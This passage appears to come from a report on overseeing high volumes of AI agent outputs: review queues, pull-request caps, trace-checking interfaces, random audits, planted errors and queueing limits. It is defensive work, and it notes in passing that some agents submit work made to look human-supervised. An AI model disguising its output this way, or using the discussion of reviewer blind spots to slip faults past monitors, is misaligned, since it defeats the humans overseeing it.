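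## Limiting the inflow and making outputs easier to check

Breaks and rotation may help people cope with a heavy review load. A team can also reduce the load by accepting fewer outputs or asking for outputs that take less time to check.

### When sending costs almost nothing

Someone can ask an agent to find and fix a bug in a stranger's project and submit the result minutes later without reading it, but the project's reviewers may need an hour to check it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) quotes a reviewer who finds it unfair when AI "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

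The effort of making a submission used to filter out weak ideas. Suppose 100 people each have an idea for a change to an open-source project, and 23 of the ideas are good. When writing the code takes a day, only 20 people bother, and 15 of them have good ideas. When it takes five minutes, all 100 submit something. Good submissions rise from 15 to 23, but reviewers with time for only 20 must now choose from 100. If they can't tell in advance which are good, they will find four or five good ones on average instead of 15.

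Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* cites a Yale study of 5 million cover letters on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. As applicants used AI to tailor their letters, the correlation between tailoring and getting a callback fell by 51%, and employers relied more on work history.

Similarly, the lead maintainer of Pydantic AI, an open-source toolkit for building agents, writes on the Pydantic site that a big pull request no longer shows code reviewers that anyone thought hard about it, or even needed the feature.

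### Three open requests per person

Apache DataFusion, the open-source query engine, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Andrew Lamb, one of its maintainers, describes how they responded (Lamb, 2026). He used to feel that maintainers owed a review to anyone who had learned the system well enough to propose a change. But one account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours, and some accounts submitted more than 500. Lamb concluded that most new submissions came from short prompts, with little or no human checking.

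The project first limited contributors without write access to three open pull requests each, not counting drafts. This limit automatically slows submissions when reviewers fall behind. One person can submit at most one pull request every five days if each stays open for 15 days on average, or one every ten days if the average rises to 30. By contrast, a daily limit like the one Meta sets for its runbooks allows the same inflow however long the queue is.

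The limit of three per contributor doesn't cap the whole queue, because 200 contributors could still have 600 pull requests open. The number of first-time contributors each month more than tripled between June and October. Limiting the number of pull requests also gives people a reason to make each one larger. At Valkey, an open-source database, pull requests rose by about 30% and the lines changed by about 500%, according to TFiR, so the average pull request became about 4.6 times as large. Apache DataFusion's guide asks people to split changes of 500 lines or more, but someone who splits a change into five parts can have only three of them reviewed at once.

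DataFusion also began declining pull requests from fully autonomous agents. Reviewers can reject these quickly if they can recognise them. Some agents may read the policy and not submit anything, but others will submit work that looks as though a person supervised it.

Maintainers then started closing pull requests that they were unlikely to review. A script labels unusually prolific authors, and maintainers close those authors' pull requests much sooner if comments go unanswered or the replies are clearly unedited agent output. This shortens the queue without anyone reading more code. The project loses little by closing a pull request that nobody would have read, although some of the closed ones probably contained good fixes.

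The fourth measure moved most automated testing to contributors' own GitHub accounts. On some days in the autumn, tests had waited more than seven hours to start, and the move cut the time to run them to minutes. The change saves computing capacity rather than reviewers' time. The project still runs the full tests itself before merging.

The backlog was still growing when Lamb described these measures on 1 December. It might have grown faster without them, but nobody can tell by how much, because the project made several changes within a few months and had no comparison group. None of the measures added people who understand the code. Lamb now plans to spend most review time on contributors who use DataFusion and want to learn it, which could eventually produce more reviewers.

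Latent Space reports that tldraw and Flue go further and refuse all outside pull requests, partly because most are AI-generated, and that their maintainers prefer to run their own agents. A maintainer's agent can start from the project's priorities. But a project that refuses outside contributions will miss faults that only outsiders would find. *AI creates asymmetric pressure on Open Source* describes a researcher who used AI tools to send hundreds of possible issues to curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Two maintainers merged about 50 fixes from the first batch. A limit of three open reports would have delayed most of those fixes.

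### What earns a full reading

Even when the number of submissions is limited, reviewers must still decide which ones deserve their time. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries how they decide, and 78% of them had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Two-thirds wanted automated tests to pass before they started, 57% wanted a clear description or statement of intent, and 42% cared that a known person would maintain the code after the merge. Vague, generic descriptions led 65% to postpone or skip a review, and very large, undivided changes led 51% to do so.

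Passing tests is often not enough for people to accept code without an explanation. Rahman and colleagues asked about refactors, which are meant to reorganise code without changing its behaviour. If the tests passed, 52% of respondents would probably accept a human-written refactor without further explanation, compared with 20% for an AI-written one. The question about AI always came second and put more emphasis on explanation, so the real gap may be smaller. Some caution makes sense, because existing tests may not cover behaviour that a refactor accidentally changes.

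Some respondents wanted evidence suited to the change, such as a benchmark for a claim about speed, or a trial run and a rollback plan for a database migration. When judging newcomers, 82% gave a lot of weight to a professional response to the first feedback, and 81% to testing evidence beyond "it works for me". Only 23% gave as much weight to an active GitHub profile.

These answers show what reviewers look for, but Rahman and colleagues didn't test whether pull requests with these features have fewer faults. Respondents may also have described themselves as more patient than they are. Only 13% said they would close a newcomer's pull request that looked like unmodified AI output, yet closing pull requests aggressively is the most common countermeasure in projects' written AI policies.

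### Signals that agents can produce

An agent can write a clear description, keep a change small and promise that its user will maintain the code. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* describes how AutoGPT, an open-source agent project, warned agents that it would automatically close any pull request that didn't follow its template. The agents complied before the project switched the automation on. Human contributors sometimes needed more leeway. The template gives reviewers useful information, but following it is weak evidence that a person understands the change.

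A signal separates careful contributors from careless ones only if producing it takes the careless ones much more effort. Suppose a merged pull request is worth an hour of work to anyone who submits one. Explaining the change takes 15 minutes for someone who understands it and three hours for someone who must first learn the code, so only the first person will write an explanation. If an agent can write a convincing one in a minute, both will submit it.

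Rahman and colleagues argue that it is hard for contributors to respond well to feedback on a change they don't understand. However, their replies are becoming a weaker test of their understanding, because an agent may understand the code well enough to answer for them. Lamb can still spot some unedited agent replies, but those from a better agent would be harder to recognize. A live conversation would be harder to delegate, but it would take up the reviewer's time.

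Evidence that a reviewer can rerun is useful no matter who produced it. If a test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, the change fixes the tested case, even if an agent wrote both the change and the test. But the test doesn't show whether the change works in other cases, as with the online shop's double-click test.

Demanding more evidence also makes it harder for honest newcomers to contribute. Colas (2025), in *Open source maintenance, new contributors, and AI agents*, estimated that one in every two or three pull requests from new contributors to Wagtail, a system for managing websites, seemed to come from a robot. Suppose 100 newcomers each submit one pull request, half of the requests come from robots, and maintainers wrongly suspect one in five of the rest. Ten people who did the work themselves would then be under suspicion, with no earlier contributions to the project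 to show.

Some projects avoid guessing by applying a rule to every newcomer. Godot Engine (2026), which makes software for building games, announced that people with three or fewer merged pull requests would need permission to submit new features or large reorganisations. They can first build trust through bug fixes and documentation. The rule is predictable and hard to satisfy with a polished description, but it delays a newcomer whose first idea is a valuable feature.

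Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 294 repositories in which projects merged one-time contributors' work about 18% less often than otherwise expected. Either worse submissions or stricter treatment could explain the gap.

### Moving work back to authors

A company can ask its employees to do more before requesting a review, though it can't turn them away as it could strangers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and 2,590 survey responses. Of the respondents who could compare, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier.

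About 640 respondents said which measures they had used or seen used, and picked the two they found most helpful:

| Measure | Used or seen | In their top two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| Teams write down implicit knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages review | 27% | 16% |
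| Authors request review only when the change is ready | 41% | 15% |
| The team blocks changes above a certain size | 18% | 11% |
| Reviewers get training or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% |

This ranking favours common measures, because people could pick only from those they had encountered. Training comes last of the seven, but about five in six of the people who had encountered it put it in their top two. Fewer than half of those who had encountered writing down implicit knowledge ranked it that high. Training might rank much higher if more teams tried it, although the teams that already have may be unusually suited to it.

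Newman and colleagues tried four measures of AI use and exposure, and none was associated with less difficulty keeping up with code review. People who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty, most likely because overloaded reviewers turn to AI for help, so this doesn't show that the tools slow anyone down. Most respondents said that AI had made their reviews faster and better.

Total review work can grow even when each review gets faster. If AI cut the time per change by 20% and the number of changes rose by 36%, reviewers would spend 9% more time in total. AI comments also need checking, and 28% of respondents said checking them was difficult or slow at least half the time.

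Newman and colleagues therefore recommend that authors run the AI review and deal with its comments before a colleague sees the change. The author then sorts the comments, and may understand the change better as a result. One engineering manager reruns the AI review to check that authors have done this. But an author can pass every comment straight back to the agent, and a clean AI review doesn't rule out faults that the writing and reviewing models both miss.

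Managers can also reduce the inflow by changing what they reward. One interviewee described having to merge three pull requests a week, which matters in performance reviews. With such a target, people gain more by splitting one useful change into three than by writing one that is easy to understand. Removing the target would cost no money and wouldn't require anyone to judge whether a change came from AI.

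These findings describe what people at one company found useful, and Newman and colleagues didn't measure faults or review times. Only about 9% of the people they invited gave usable responses, and those struggling with reviews may have been more likely to answer.

### From 1,200 lines to 191

Putting the same change in another form can make it much easier to check, which raises k, the speed at which review finds faults. Lamb describes a DataFusion pull request that was hard to verify in its first version, which had more than 1,200 lines of code and tests. After several rounds of changes, the project merged a 191-line version that clearly showed how the program's behaviour would change.

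If a reviewer reads 120 lines in half an hour, as in the refund example, 1,200 lines take five hours and 191 take about 48 minutes. Asking for the shorter version takes some of the time saved, but the shorter version also helps everyone who reads the code later. Length alone isn't a good target, because an author could also shorten a change by deleting tests the reviewer needs.

A design decision can replace a series of reviews. Different contributors kept sending DataFusion small patches for particular kinds of nested database query, and each patch introduced bugs that gave wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting these patches and began working on one design for the general case. Closer review might have caught some of the bugs, but it would not have stopped more patches from arriving.

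### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

When an agent has done research instead of writing code, the reviewer may have to check a long trace, which records the agent's steps and stated reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check such traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent browses the web while a person supervises.

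In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. The trace was detailed, but participants found it repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else.

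The second study compared three summaries. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap. However, participants who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable, and an agent can follow a sensible plan but still misread a price at one step.

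For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. A green tick marked each requirement the agent had met, a question mark meant its status was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement brought up the relevant steps and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with the original interface and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. The published averages imply these counts:

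| | Original interface | New interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers judged correctly, out of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers caught, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing one, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught errors about 15% faster with the new interface but didn't catch more of them. The two extra correct judgements came from people accepting sound answers instead of rejecting them. Across all the answers, the average time fell by only 5%, so a team with the same review budget could check about 5% more outputs. With 12 participants, even the time saving could be due to chance.

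The rise in confidence is a bigger concern, because a reviewer who feels sure has less reason to look further or ask a colleague. The ticks may have contributed to it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added them by hand but relied on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. Ticks based on an independent check would give people better grounds for confidence.

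Participants found the list of assumptions useful, and a similar list could help with code. For the shop's refund fix, the reviewer would tick off a requirement such as "never refund the same order twice" and might approve the change. An assumption such as "each order has at most one refund" would immediately look wrong to someone who knows that customers return items separately. However, the agent might not recognise that it had made this assumption, and so might leave it off the list.

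A team that changes how it presents outputs should test the new format on outputs with known faults and count how many its reviewers catch. Asking reviewers whether they feel more certain could make a worse format look like an improvement.

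## Checking the outputs nobody reviewed

A team can use known faults to test reviewers only on the outputs they read. Suppose the online shop's agents produce 10,000 outputs in a quarter. The triage rules flag 500, and reviewers read them all and find 40 faults. Nobody reads the other 9,500. Every recorded fault was in a flagged output, so the rules would appear to have worked perfectly even if the unread outputs contained 500 more faults.

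Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A judge finds out whether a defendant would miss a court date only by releasing that defendant on bail. The known outcomes therefore come from defendants a judge considered safe enough to release, who aren't a random sample.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the same problem at a company that made small loans. The company knew which approved borrowers had repaid, so it could test an AI system that was stricter than its loan officers. It couldn't test a more lenient one, because nobody knew whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

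In triage, the shop can look back and count the faults it would have missed by flagging only 250 outputs, but not those it would have found by flagging 1,000, because nobody read the additional outputs. It can therefore use its records to justify reading fewer outputs but not more, unless faults in unread outputs come to light on their own. D'Amour explains that one way to set limits is to assume first that every unknown case turned out well, then that every one turned out badly. For the shop, this puts the total between 40 and 9,540 faults.

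### Nothing found in 300

To narrow that range, the team needs an audit sample, a set of outputs picked at random for full review regardless of their score. A program should pick them, because if reviewers choose outputs that look interesting, nobody can tell how well those represent the rest.

Suppose a share p of the unread outputs is faulty. The chance that n random readings all come up clean is

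(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−np)

If the fault rate is p, the chance of finding no faults in n random outputs falls to about 5% when np equals ln(20), or about 3. So if a team reads n random outputs and finds no faults, it can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

If the shop reads 300 of 10,000 unread outputs and finds no faults, the fault rate is probably below 1%. There could still be about 100 faults, which may be far more than a manager would guess from 300 clean checks.

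*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the search was before relying on a count of zero. If the shop's readers notice only 60% of faults, 300 readings are worth about 180 perfect readings. The limit then rises from 1% to about 1.7%, or 167 faults.

### Three finds that stand for sixty

When an audit finds faults, the team can estimate the total by weighting each one by the inverse of its chance of being selected. Suppose the shop audits 475 of its 9,500 unflagged outputs and finds three faults. Each output had a 1 in 20 chance of being selected, so each fault counts as 20, and the estimated total is 60.

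| | Outputs | Read | Faults found | Each stands for | Estimated faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 475 | 3 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 10,000 | 975 | 43 | | 100 |

Triage therefore caught about 40 of 100 faults. The rules rank outputs well, since a flagged output is nearly 13 times as likely to be faulty as an unflagged one. They still miss most of the faults because there are 19 times as many unflagged outputs as flagged ones.

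But with only three faults found, the unflagged outputs could contain anywhere from about 12 to 175, so triage might have caught as many as 77% of all faults or as few as 19%. If the shop read four times as many outputs and found 12 faults, the range would narrow to between 31 and 105. At half an hour each, those 1,900 readings would take 950 hours, or almost six months of a forty-hour weekly review budget. A team could spread the work over a longer period, but if the model changed during that time, the earlier readings would be a poor guide.

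It can also read a larger share of the outputs where it expects more faults. Suppose 45 of the 60 unflagged faults are in the 1,500 outputs that scored just below the cut-off. Reading one in seven of those and one in 30 of the rest takes about as many readings as before, and reduces the typical error in the estimate from about 34 faults to about 27. Each fault found in the first group then counts as seven in the estimate, and each fault found in the rest counts as 30. Every output must have some chance of selection, however low its score, because weighting cannot correct for a group that nobody samples.

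### Faults that readers miss

These estimates assume that reviewers notice every fault they read. A team can test this with planted errors, which are known faults inserted into the review stream. Suppose the shop mixes 30 planted errors into the flagged and audited outputs, and reviewers catch 18, or 60%. If they catch natural faults at the same rate, the estimated total rises from 100 to about 167, with 67 in flagged outputs and 100 in the rest.

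Triage still sent 40% of the faults to reviewers, but the reviewers approved 27 of those 67, so the share they stopped falls from 40% to 24%. A better risk score wouldn't have helped with the 27, because someone had already read those outputs. Thirty planted errors also give only a rough catch rate. The true rate could plausibly be from 41% to 77%, which would put the total between about 130 and 246 even if the audit's estimate were exact.

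The bigger uncertainty is whether planted and natural faults are equally hard to find. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that scores teaching videos. Experts checked its scores, including some that the researchers had made wrong on purpose. They caught 29% of the errors when the score was off by two points, 41% at three points and 55% at four. Correcting the shop's estimate with the catch rate for two-point errors would give 345 faults, while the rate for four-point errors would give 182. The experts also objected to 10% of the correct scores, so some of their catches may have been luck.

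A team should therefore vary how its planted errors can be found. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight defects in an AI-written plan for a data analysis and in the notebook of results. Five were visible in the text. For example, the analysis was meant to measure how many people had adopted a software tool, but it excluded everyone who had never used it. The other three could be found only by comparing a claim with its evidence. The researchers counted a catch only if they could link it to words the participant had written, so a generous grader could not give credit for a vague complaint.

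People can also judge the planted errors before anyone uses them. In *Tampered ML* (2026), reviewers saw a published machine learning experiment beside a version with an inserted flaw, and chose the sounder design without knowing which was which. They then learned what the flaw was and judged whether it was fair and consequential. This removes trivial or debatable errors, but it can't show that the rest resemble the mistakes AI systems make. Litvak, who planted 100 errors in psychology papers, acknowledges that nobody knows how the mix of planted errors compares with the errors in real papers.

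### Weapons in the luggage

Airports have used planted errors for years. Many have X-ray machines that add a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. The screener gets feedback on each one. The added images also make threats appear more often, which helps because people tend to miss what they rarely see. At many airports, EU rules require screeners to retrain and pass a test before they go back to work if their catch rate falls below a minimum.

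In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied a European airport where screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images, including extra images that screeners had missed. After adjusting for those extra images, the researchers found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it was somewhere no attacker would hide it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

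Even if screeners caught all the unrealistic images, they would still have caught about 82% of the realistic ones to reach 88% overall, so these flaws alone could not have inflated the catch rate by much. A greater danger, which Riz à Porta and colleagues also raise, is that screeners learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. Screeners rated 65% of the images with loose items in a tray as flawed or unrealistic, compared with 8% of those with a bag.

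Reviewers of AI outputs could learn a pattern in the same way. If every planted fault in the shop's code is a reversed comparison sign, reviewers will start looking for those, and their catch rate will rise even if they find no more natural faults. The shop can test for this by occasionally planting a new kind of fault and comparing how often reviewers catch it with how often they catch the familiar kinds.

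### Cases that never happened

A forensic laboratory in Houston goes to more trouble to disguise its tests. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the laboratory's quality division, which is separate from the sections that analyse evidence, invents cases. Staff studied ordinary police submissions to copy their packaging, wording and types of offence. They give each case a fictitious suspect, a plausible address and a real police case number, and deliver the evidence through the police property room.

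From 2015 to 2018, the division submitted 973 such samples. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests. Those figures measure how well the samples were disguised, which matters because people may work differently when they know they are being tested, as *Blind testing in firearms* points out. In a 1977 study that Hundl and colleagues cite, laboratories made more misses and more false alarms on disguised samples than on declared ones.

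The laboratory also has to keep its invented cases out of real investigations. It keeps the DNA profiles of staff and purchased samples in an internal database, which analysts must check before sending a profile to the national database. Its fingerprint tests involve only property and nonviolent crimes, because its procedures limit searches for those crimes to a local database.

A team reviewing AI outputs needs similar protection, since reviewers will approve some of the planted errors. Anthropic protected its paid testers' sessions by changing only the text they saw. The online shop could plant faults in copies of real pull requests and set its release system to block every copy on a list hidden from reviewers. Someone who doesn't review should keep the list. The shop must also leave planted faults out of its fault counts and out of any code that agents might later copy.

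### Planted failures for AI agents

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) advises planting errors in the stream of approval requests and measuring how many the human overseers catch. The framework, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August, recommends using synthetic failures, known bad outputs and replays of near misses. For a replay, people first judge the old case with plenty of time and resources, and the organisation then compares that judgement with what overseers catch under their normal load.

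Replays avoid much of the realism problem because the faults occurred naturally. However, they include only faults that somebody eventually noticed, which may be easier to find than the ones still hidden.

Reid and colleagues also recommend a maximum workload for each reviewer, set separately for each level of risk. The organisation would track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each, how often they overrule the agent and how many planted errors they catch. When the load exceeds the maximum, the organisation would slow the agents down, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers.

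Each organisation has to decide the maximum number of outputs a reviewer should read a day, and planted errors could help by measuring the catch rate at different loads. Suppose 5% of outputs are faulty, and a reviewer catches 60% of faults when reading 20 outputs a day and 40% when reading 40. The reviewer would stop 0.6 faults a day when reading 20 outputs and 0.8 when reading 40. If the catch rate at 40 outputs fell to 25%, the reviewer would stop only 0.5. A falling catch rate alone therefore does not justify reducing the load when the alternative is leaving outputs unread. The limit should be near the point where the total number of faults caught stops rising, or lower for outputs whose stakes justify a more reliable reading.

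When several agents share a task, a fault may come from how they handed work to one another, so reading a single output may not reveal it. Reid and colleagues suggest picking finished tasks and asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. The organisation would record how accurate the reconstructions were and which handoffs the reviewers missed.

These recommendations draw on existing research and consultation with practitioners, but nobody has yet published a trial of them all together. The published uses of planted errors with AI outputs since 2025 seem to be one-off experiments rather than permanent programmes like the airports'. A company that ran such a programme for a year and published its catch rates would fill a large gap in the evidence.

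### The lawyers' discard test

Lawyers have long checked what a selection process leaves out. In US lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents, which can mean searching hundreds of thousands of emails. Lawyers use search terms or AI to select documents, then read a random sample of the rest, which they call an elusion test. In *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a 2023 order in a patent dispute, the court-appointed special master Philip Favro called it a "standard quality assurance practice".

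Deal Genius had read 2,397 of about 590,000 discarded documents and found two relevant ones. Favro estimated that about 530 relevant documents remained in the discards, which had since grown to 662,502. With only two relevant documents found, the true number could plausibly have been anywhere from about 70 to 2,000.

A new search term then turned up 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. A 0.4% sample would miss all 28 about nine times in ten even if the lawyers did everything right, so this was little reason to doubt the test, as Favro did. Random sampling can estimate how much is missing, but it is a poor way to find particular documents. Favro was still sensible to order a further targeted search, and a review team could likewise search for similar outputs whenever its audit finds a fault.

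The share of discards that are relevant can also be misleading. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues imagine a million documents, of which 100,000 are relevant. The lawyers discard 900,000, and 5% of those are relevant. That 5% is 45,000 documents, so the search found only 55% of the relevant ones. Likewise, only 0.6% of the shop's unflagged outputs were faulty, but those accounted for an estimated 60% of the faults.

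A discard test can even give a perfect result for a poor review. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* discusses a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which 24 people and a learning program searched 45,004 documents from an archive on opioid marketing. The program chose which documents people should read. A sample of the documents it had set aside contained nothing relevant, so the test result was that the team had found 100% of the relevant documents. The estimate from a random sample of the whole collection was 64%. People had read the missing documents and wrongly marked them as irrelevant, so the discard test didn't cover them.

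Even the 64% depended on one expert's reading of 1,000 documents. The expert marked 73 as relevant, then added ten more after seeing an AI model's reasons for including them. Cameron points out that the expert may have missed those ten the first time, or the AI's reasons may have persuaded the expert to add documents that weren't relevant. The study had no second expert to determine which was true.

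Some courts now require samples from every group, including documents that reviewers read and rejected, according to ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. Its author works for a company that provides such services and advised the plaintiffs in both recent cases it cites, but the Redgrave result supports the same approach. ACEDS also warns that people checking a sample may be biased if they know that someone has already judged every document in it irrelevant. A review team can reduce this bias by mixing audited outputs with flagged ones and hiding their scores.

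The shop should therefore audit the outputs its reviewers approved as well as the ones they never saw. If the reviewers missed 27 faults among the 460 flagged outputs they approved, a second reader who checked 100 of these would come across about six. Unlike planted errors, this tests reviewers on faults that occurred naturally. But the second reader may miss the same faults as the first, so at least some of the checks should go deeper, for example by reproducing the work independently.

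### One in 100,000

An audit works best for fairly common faults. In the example based on Meta's risk score, one in 2,250 unflagged changes was bad, so a random sample of 475 would contain no bad changes about 81% of the time.

A team must read about 3/f outputs to have a 95% chance that at least one contains a fault that occurs with frequency f. For a fault that occurs once in 100,000 outputs, that is 300,000 outputs. At half an hour each, reading them would take about 72 years on the shop's budget of forty hours a week.

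A fault that occurs in only 1 in 100,000 outputs can still account for most of the expected loss. If it would cost $20 million, it adds $200 to the expected loss from every output, which is more than the $75 it costs to read one. Reading 10,000 outputs without finding the fault would not rule out a rate of 3 in 10,000, or an expected loss of $6,000 per output. The audit also offers little direct protection, because a team that reads 5% of its unflagged outputs has only a 1 in 20 chance of reading the one that causes the disaster.

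The team has to protect against such faults by limiting what any single output can do, for example by restricting an agent's permissions or delaying irreversible actions. It can test those limits without waiting for a fault to occur. The shop could have an agent try to delete every customer record in an isolated copy of its systems and see whether anything stops it. Such a test can cover a disaster that has never happened, if someone has thought of it.

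## Revising the rules as models and workloads change

The online shop audited its unread outputs at the end of a quarter, when all 10,000 had arrived. During the quarter, outputs arrive one at a time, and reviewers must decide whether to review each one in depth without knowing what will come next. Their record of faults is also out of date, because many faults do visible harm only weeks later.

Suppose each fault in accepted work has a 1 in 30 chance of coming to light on any given day. If an agent introduced faults at a steady rate over the past 60 days, only about 57% of them would have surfaced by now. A 60-day record without incidents is therefore limited evidence that the agent's work is sound, especially its latest work.

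### Sixty days is a long time

Meta's RADAR checks a runbook's past 60 days before treating its changes as trusted. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, GPT-5.3-Codex 56 days later, GPT-5.4 28 days after that, and GPT-5.5 after another 49 days. A team that switched models on each release day would have collected fewer than 60 days of results on each of the first three.

Teams can stay on an older model for a while. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, after which requests to that model fail (*Model deprecations*). Make, an automation service, warned its users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that anything running on Claude Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 would stop working after that date unless they chose a replacement. With the minimum notice, a team can build a 60-day record for the successor only if it starts using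 it on the day the notice arrives. Some changes come without notice, because providers also update hosted models without changing the version number (Chishti, 2026, *Test Before You Deploy*).

Professional evaluators also have trouble keeping up with new models. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR added its result for GPT-5.2 on 4 February 2026, the day before GPT-5.3-Codex came out.

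The work people give agents also changes. METR's main measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model would complete about half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows by 46% in 60 days. If the shop gives its agents longer jobs as soon as they can handle them, a good record on one-hour fixes is weak evidence of how well they will do the day-long rewrites that follow.

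The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, and rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis counted failed human attempts.

But the trend describes tidy test tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared it with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Estimates based on METR's measure put the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time at 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend implied. A review team is better off tracking the length of its own agents' tasks than assuming it doubles on schedule.

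### Ten reviews an hour

Suppose one reviewer skims an average of 10 outputs an hour, and outputs arrive at random. If review times also vary randomly, in the way the simplest queueing model assumes, the average time from an output's arrival to the end of its review is

1 / (reviews per hour − arrivals per hour)

in hours. Multiplying that time by the arrival rate gives the average number of outputs waiting or under review.

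| Arrivals an hour | Average time | Average number in the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 19 |
| 10 or more | No steady state | Keeps growing |

A 19% increase in arrivals, from 8 to 9.5 an hour, makes the average time from arrival to completed review four times as long. The reviewer can't use idle minutes from a quiet spell to handle the next rush, and the share of time free to clear the backlog after a rush falls from a fifth to a twentieth.

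If a reviewer can check 10 outputs an hour and 10 arrive each hour, there is no slack, and the backlog tends to keep growing. If 12 arrive, it grows by two an hour, or 80 in a forty-hour week. A manager who plans to fill every hour of review time can therefore expect the backlog not to level off.

### The bottom of the pile

The formula for dividing review time applies when the shop can compare all its outputs at once. In a live queue, the nearest equivalent is to read the highest-ranked output waiting.

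Suppose 6 high-risk outputs and 3.5 routine ones arrive each hour. If the reviewer handles them in order of arrival, both kinds take 2 hours on average. Always handling high-risk outputs first cuts their average to about 20 minutes but raises the average for routine ones to nearly 5 hours, which is usually a good trade. But if high-risk arrivals rise to 10 an hour, the reviewer will eventually stop reaching routine outputs at all, which queueing theorists call starvation.

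Starvation, where low-ranked outputs never get reviewed, is easy to overlook because the important work still moves quickly. If 12 outputs arrive each hour and the reviewer reads about 10, always picking the top-ranked one next, roughly the lowest sixth never get read. This creates a cut-off that nobody chose, and the people who want those outputs don't know whether to keep waiting.

| Remedy | What the team does | What it gives up |
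| --- | --- | --- |
| Ageing | Raises an output's rank the longer it waits | Speed on important outputs |
| Expiry | Sends an output back unread after a set time | Some useful work, after a wait |
| Rejection | Refuses new outputs while the queue is full | Some useful work, at once |
| Raised threshold | Accepts more low-scoring outputs unread | Protection against faults in them |

Ageing, which raises an output's priority the longer it waits, works well for short rushes. If the shop ranks outputs by the dollars of loss that review would avert, and adds $10 for each hour of waiting, a $50 output ranks equal to a new $200 one after 15 hours. But ageing doesn't give reviewers more time, so when arrivals exceed capacity for weeks, it only spreads the delay to outputs that should have gone first.

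A lasting overload needs one of the other three options. Expiry suits work that loses its value, such as a patch to code that someone has since rewritten, but agents may resubmit expired outputs and refill the queue. Rejection gives a quicker answer, so an agent's operator can pause it instead of letting it produce work that nobody will read. But if the shop rejects everything when the queue is full, it may turn away an urgent security fix.

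Raising the threshold is best when faults do little harm and are easy to reverse. The shadow price of review time, m, can be used to set the new level. But if the threshold rises automatically as the queue grows, anyone who submits 500 harmless changes can get a harmful one accepted unread. Some outputs, such as changes to payments, should never be accepted unread, however long the queue gets.

### A running total of faults

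A team also has to notice when its agents start making more mistakes. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a method for quality control that works well here, the cumulative-sum test. After each review, the team updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + x − a)

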